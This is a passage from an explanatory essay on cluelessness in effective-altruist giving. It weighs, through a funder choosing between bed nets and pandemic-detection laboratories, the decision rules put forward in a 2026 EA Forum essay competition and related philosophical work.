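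A money pump is a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave a person worse off. Suppose the funder starts with the nets plus one extra life saved, and swaps them for the laboratories because neither option is better. The funder then swaps the laboratories for the nets alone, for the same reason, and ends up saving one fewer life with no gain in return. Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to argue that rational people must be able to rank all their options.

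DiGiovanni points out that the argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that people should judge each choice only by the options still ahead of them. Someone who rejects this principle can remember giving up the nets plus one life and refuse to end with the nets alone, which seems sensible.

Even if these objections show that the funder should have a complete ranking, they don't show which one. A funder who always uses a credence of 45% can avoid the money pump as easily as one who always uses 53%, but the two will spend the billion dollars differently.

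### The 2026 essay competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collects the selected essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that there were 76 entries, judged by DiGiovanni, Mogensen and the researcher Jesse Clifton. The judges chose three winners but withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Their decision to withhold it is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni and Mogensen had both published arguments for cluelessness.

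*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026) won first prize. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the paper with the asteroid example, imagines a proposition so obscure that a reasonable credence in it could be below 1% or above 99%. One option saves 100 people if the proposition is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one person for certain. Neither gamble beats the third option at every credence, because the first saves fewer people in expectation when the credence is below 1%, and the second saves fewer when it is above 99%.

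But a person could toss a coin to choose between the gambles. If *p* is the credence that the proposition is true, the expected number of lives saved is

½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

This is 50 whatever *p* is, so the coin toss beats saving one person even under the maximality rule. Thornley generalises the result by showing that if an option is not the best at any credence, some random mixture of the others beats it at every credence. He concludes that people should avoid such options and may choose any option that is uniquely best at some credence in their range.

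This is an exception to DiGiovanni's general conclusion, but it doesn't settle the funder's choice. The laboratories are uniquely best at a credence of 60% and the nets at 40%, so Thornley's rule permits both. Clifton objects that being best at one credence is a weak reason to choose an action that may look terrible at another. He also doubts that people can identify such actions in practice. Thornley had suggested testing whether a $5 donation could be best by comparing it with donations of $4.99 and $5.01, but he later accepted that this test doesn't rule options out.

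*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) criticises the maximality rule. Suppose that a group of beings will be tortured for life unless someone acts, and that estimates of the effect of acting range from preventing all the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. The maximality rule doesn't favour acting over doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence then rules out the estimate with the extra nanosecond, acting becomes strictly better under the rule, although almost nothing has changed. Lewis similarly objects that a single contrary estimate can prevent two options from being ranked.

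Vinding thinks one action can instead be better than another to some degree. His example measure divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. With credences of 40–60%, the laboratories' range has a midpoint of 80,000 lives and a half-width of 2 million, while the nets are worth exactly 200,000. On this measure, the nets are better by 0.06, a very slight preference. If the funder raises the bottom of the credence range from 40% to 45%, the laboratories' midpoint rises to 580,000, and they are better by about 0.25.

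Nobody can say whether the range should start at 40% or 45%. Clifton similarly objects that the boundaries are too fuzzy in practice to reach a verdict with the measure. Vinding replies that a degree of preference can be vague and still shift slightly with each piece of evidence. His torture case is a serious problem for the maximality rule, but replacing the rule helps the funder only if the evidence clearly favours one side.

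Another entry, *A note against the maximality rule*, objects that the rule discards information. A credence range of 45–65% leans towards yes, but only its ends affect the decision, so the person gets no more guidance than someone whose credence is exactly 50%. That comparison isn't quite right, because a funder with a precise credence of 50% would buy the nets, and would switch once that credence passed 50.6%.

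Toby Crisford begins *A case for ignoring unawareness* by responding that if DiGiovanni's argument is right, people seem to have no good reason to choose one action over another, so they may as well assume the argument is wrong. Crisford finds some of DiGiovanni's answers to this convincing, including that people may have other reasons to act. A funder who assumes the argument is wrong also still has to choose between 53% and 45%.

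### What different rules recommend

The funder has to do something with the money, but having to choose does not make either option better. The table shows what several rules recommend for the original laboratory programme and for one that cuts the risk ten times as much at the same cost. The nets save 200,000 lives in both cases.

| Rule | Risk cut of 1 in 100,000 | Risk cut of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
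| Best guess, with a credence of 53% | Laboratories (680,000 lives) | Laboratories (6.8 million lives) |
| Best guess, with a credence of 45% | Nets (laboratories at −920,000) | Nets (laboratories at −9.2 million) |
| Maximality, with credences of 40–60% | No ranking | No ranking |
| Reduce extinction risk before all else | Laboratories | Laboratories |
| Count present lives only | Nets (laboratories at 80,000) | Laboratories (800,000 lives) |

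Best-guess expected value is the simplest of these rules to apply. It always produces an answer and gives every piece of evidence some weight. DiGiovanni points out that people who follow it should also weigh strange and remote considerations, including ones that count against their favourite projects. For example, a funder who estimates the chance that later people will mistreat animals on other planets, then ignores it because it is speculative, is no longer using a best guess about all the consequences.

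### Putting the avoidance of ruin first

The survival argument suggests giving strong priority to avoiding ruin. In its strictest form, this means choosing whatever reduces the risk of extinction most, so a funder would choose the laboratories whatever they cost. The funder would also choose a programme that cut the risk by 1 in 10 billion, even though it would save less than one living person in expectation while 200,000 people died for lack of nets. People can always think of another remote danger, so a funder who followed this rule would never spend money on anything else.

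A milder rule gives extra weight to deaths in an extinction. Under this rule, the laboratories and the nets rank equally if each of those deaths counts as much as 2.5 ordinary ones. A funder who values humanity for its own sake could reasonably defend that weight.

The mathematics of repeated risks supports caution mainly about risks that recur. If humanity faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every century, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand centuries. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 in a single century hardly changes that figure, but making the same cut in every century would raise it by about 0.4 percentage points. The calculation therefore supports lasting institutions more than a programme that works once.

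In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that risk aversion could lead someone who cares about total welfare to prefer extinction, because the worst outcome for such a person is a long future full of misery. Suppose the funder has a credence of 53% but gives a bad future a quarter more weight than a good one of the same size. The long future then subtracts 575,000 lives instead of adding 600,000. Giving priority to avoiding ruin therefore favours the laboratories only if the funder already regards extinction as the ruin to avoid, which the survival argument assumes.

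### Setting aside what nobody can judge

The funder could instead set aside the effects whose overall direction is unclear and decide on the rest. Kollin and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea, which is known as bracketing. If the funder sets aside the whole long future, the laboratories save 80,000 lives and the nets save 200,000, so it would choose the nets. Buhler reaches his near-term priorities in a similar way.

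The result depends on which effects the funder sets aside. At current rates, about 13 billion people will be born over the next century. If the funder thinks their lives are foreseeable and probably good, the laboratories protect 21 billion people and save 210,000 lives in expectation, slightly more than the nets. DiGiovanni objects to setting effects aside in general, because the way people sort effects into those they can weigh and those they can't seems arbitrary.

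In the other essay that shared second prize, Impartial Partially (a pseudonym) tries to solve this by considering each person separately. The funder asks whether the nets or the laboratories would be better for each individual, leaves out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and combines the remaining answers. Impartial Partially defends this method on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so an overall total should not override someone with a clear complaint.

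The judges admired the essay but raised two difficulties in Aldred and Tremlett. Mogensen notes that the verdict may depend on how the funder identifies people. It might be unclear whether a policy is good for a woman named Anna, but clear that it is good for whoever is born first in 2100, even if that turns out to be Anna. DiGiovanni adds that distributing nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how these effects balance. If the funder set aside the unclear cases, they would then be left with clear verdicts for and against distributing nets and no way to combine them.

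### Simple rules of thumb

People usually make decisions without calculating expected values. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argue in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020) that simple procedures which ignore most long-run effects can be a rational response to cluelessness. A more complex procedure would take much more effort and might not lead to better decisions. This argument is a good defence of someone who gives $50 to a charity without trying to model the next million years.

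The case for simple rules is less convincing for someone with a billion dollars, who can spend longer thinking. Simple rules also conflict with one another. "Save as many lives as you can count" favours the nets, while "never neglect a danger to everyone" favours the laboratories. DiGiovanni objects to rules of thumb much as he objected to Ngo's instincts, arguing that people need some reason to believe that following them leads to better total consequences.

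### Counting only present lives

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid most of these problems in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they use ordinary cost–benefit analysis and count only the interests of people alive today. Counting only those people, the laboratories save more lives in expectation than the nets if they cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. If they cut it by 1 in 10,000, they save 800,000 lives in expectation, four times as many as the nets.

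Governments usually set an easier test. Agencies in the United States commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. For a country of 340 million people, the original 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk saves 3,400 citizens in expectation, which is worth $34 billion, or 34 times the cost. The laboratories are less cost-effective than the nets, but they would be an excellent purchase for a government that would otherwise spend the money on safer roads at home.

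Counting only present lives doesn't show that the laboratories are good for the world over the long run. With a cut of 1 in 10,000, counting the long future would still subtract 10 million lives at a credence of 45%, and the break-even credence would fall only from 50.6% to 49.7%. A funder who chooses the laboratories on this basis must therefore set the long future aside. The decision then depends on whether the cut is closer to 1 in 10,000 or to 1 in 100,000. The size of the cut is also hard to estimate, but the funder can at least study past outbreaks, test how quickly the laboratories identify a new virus, and count how often similar laboratories have had accidents.
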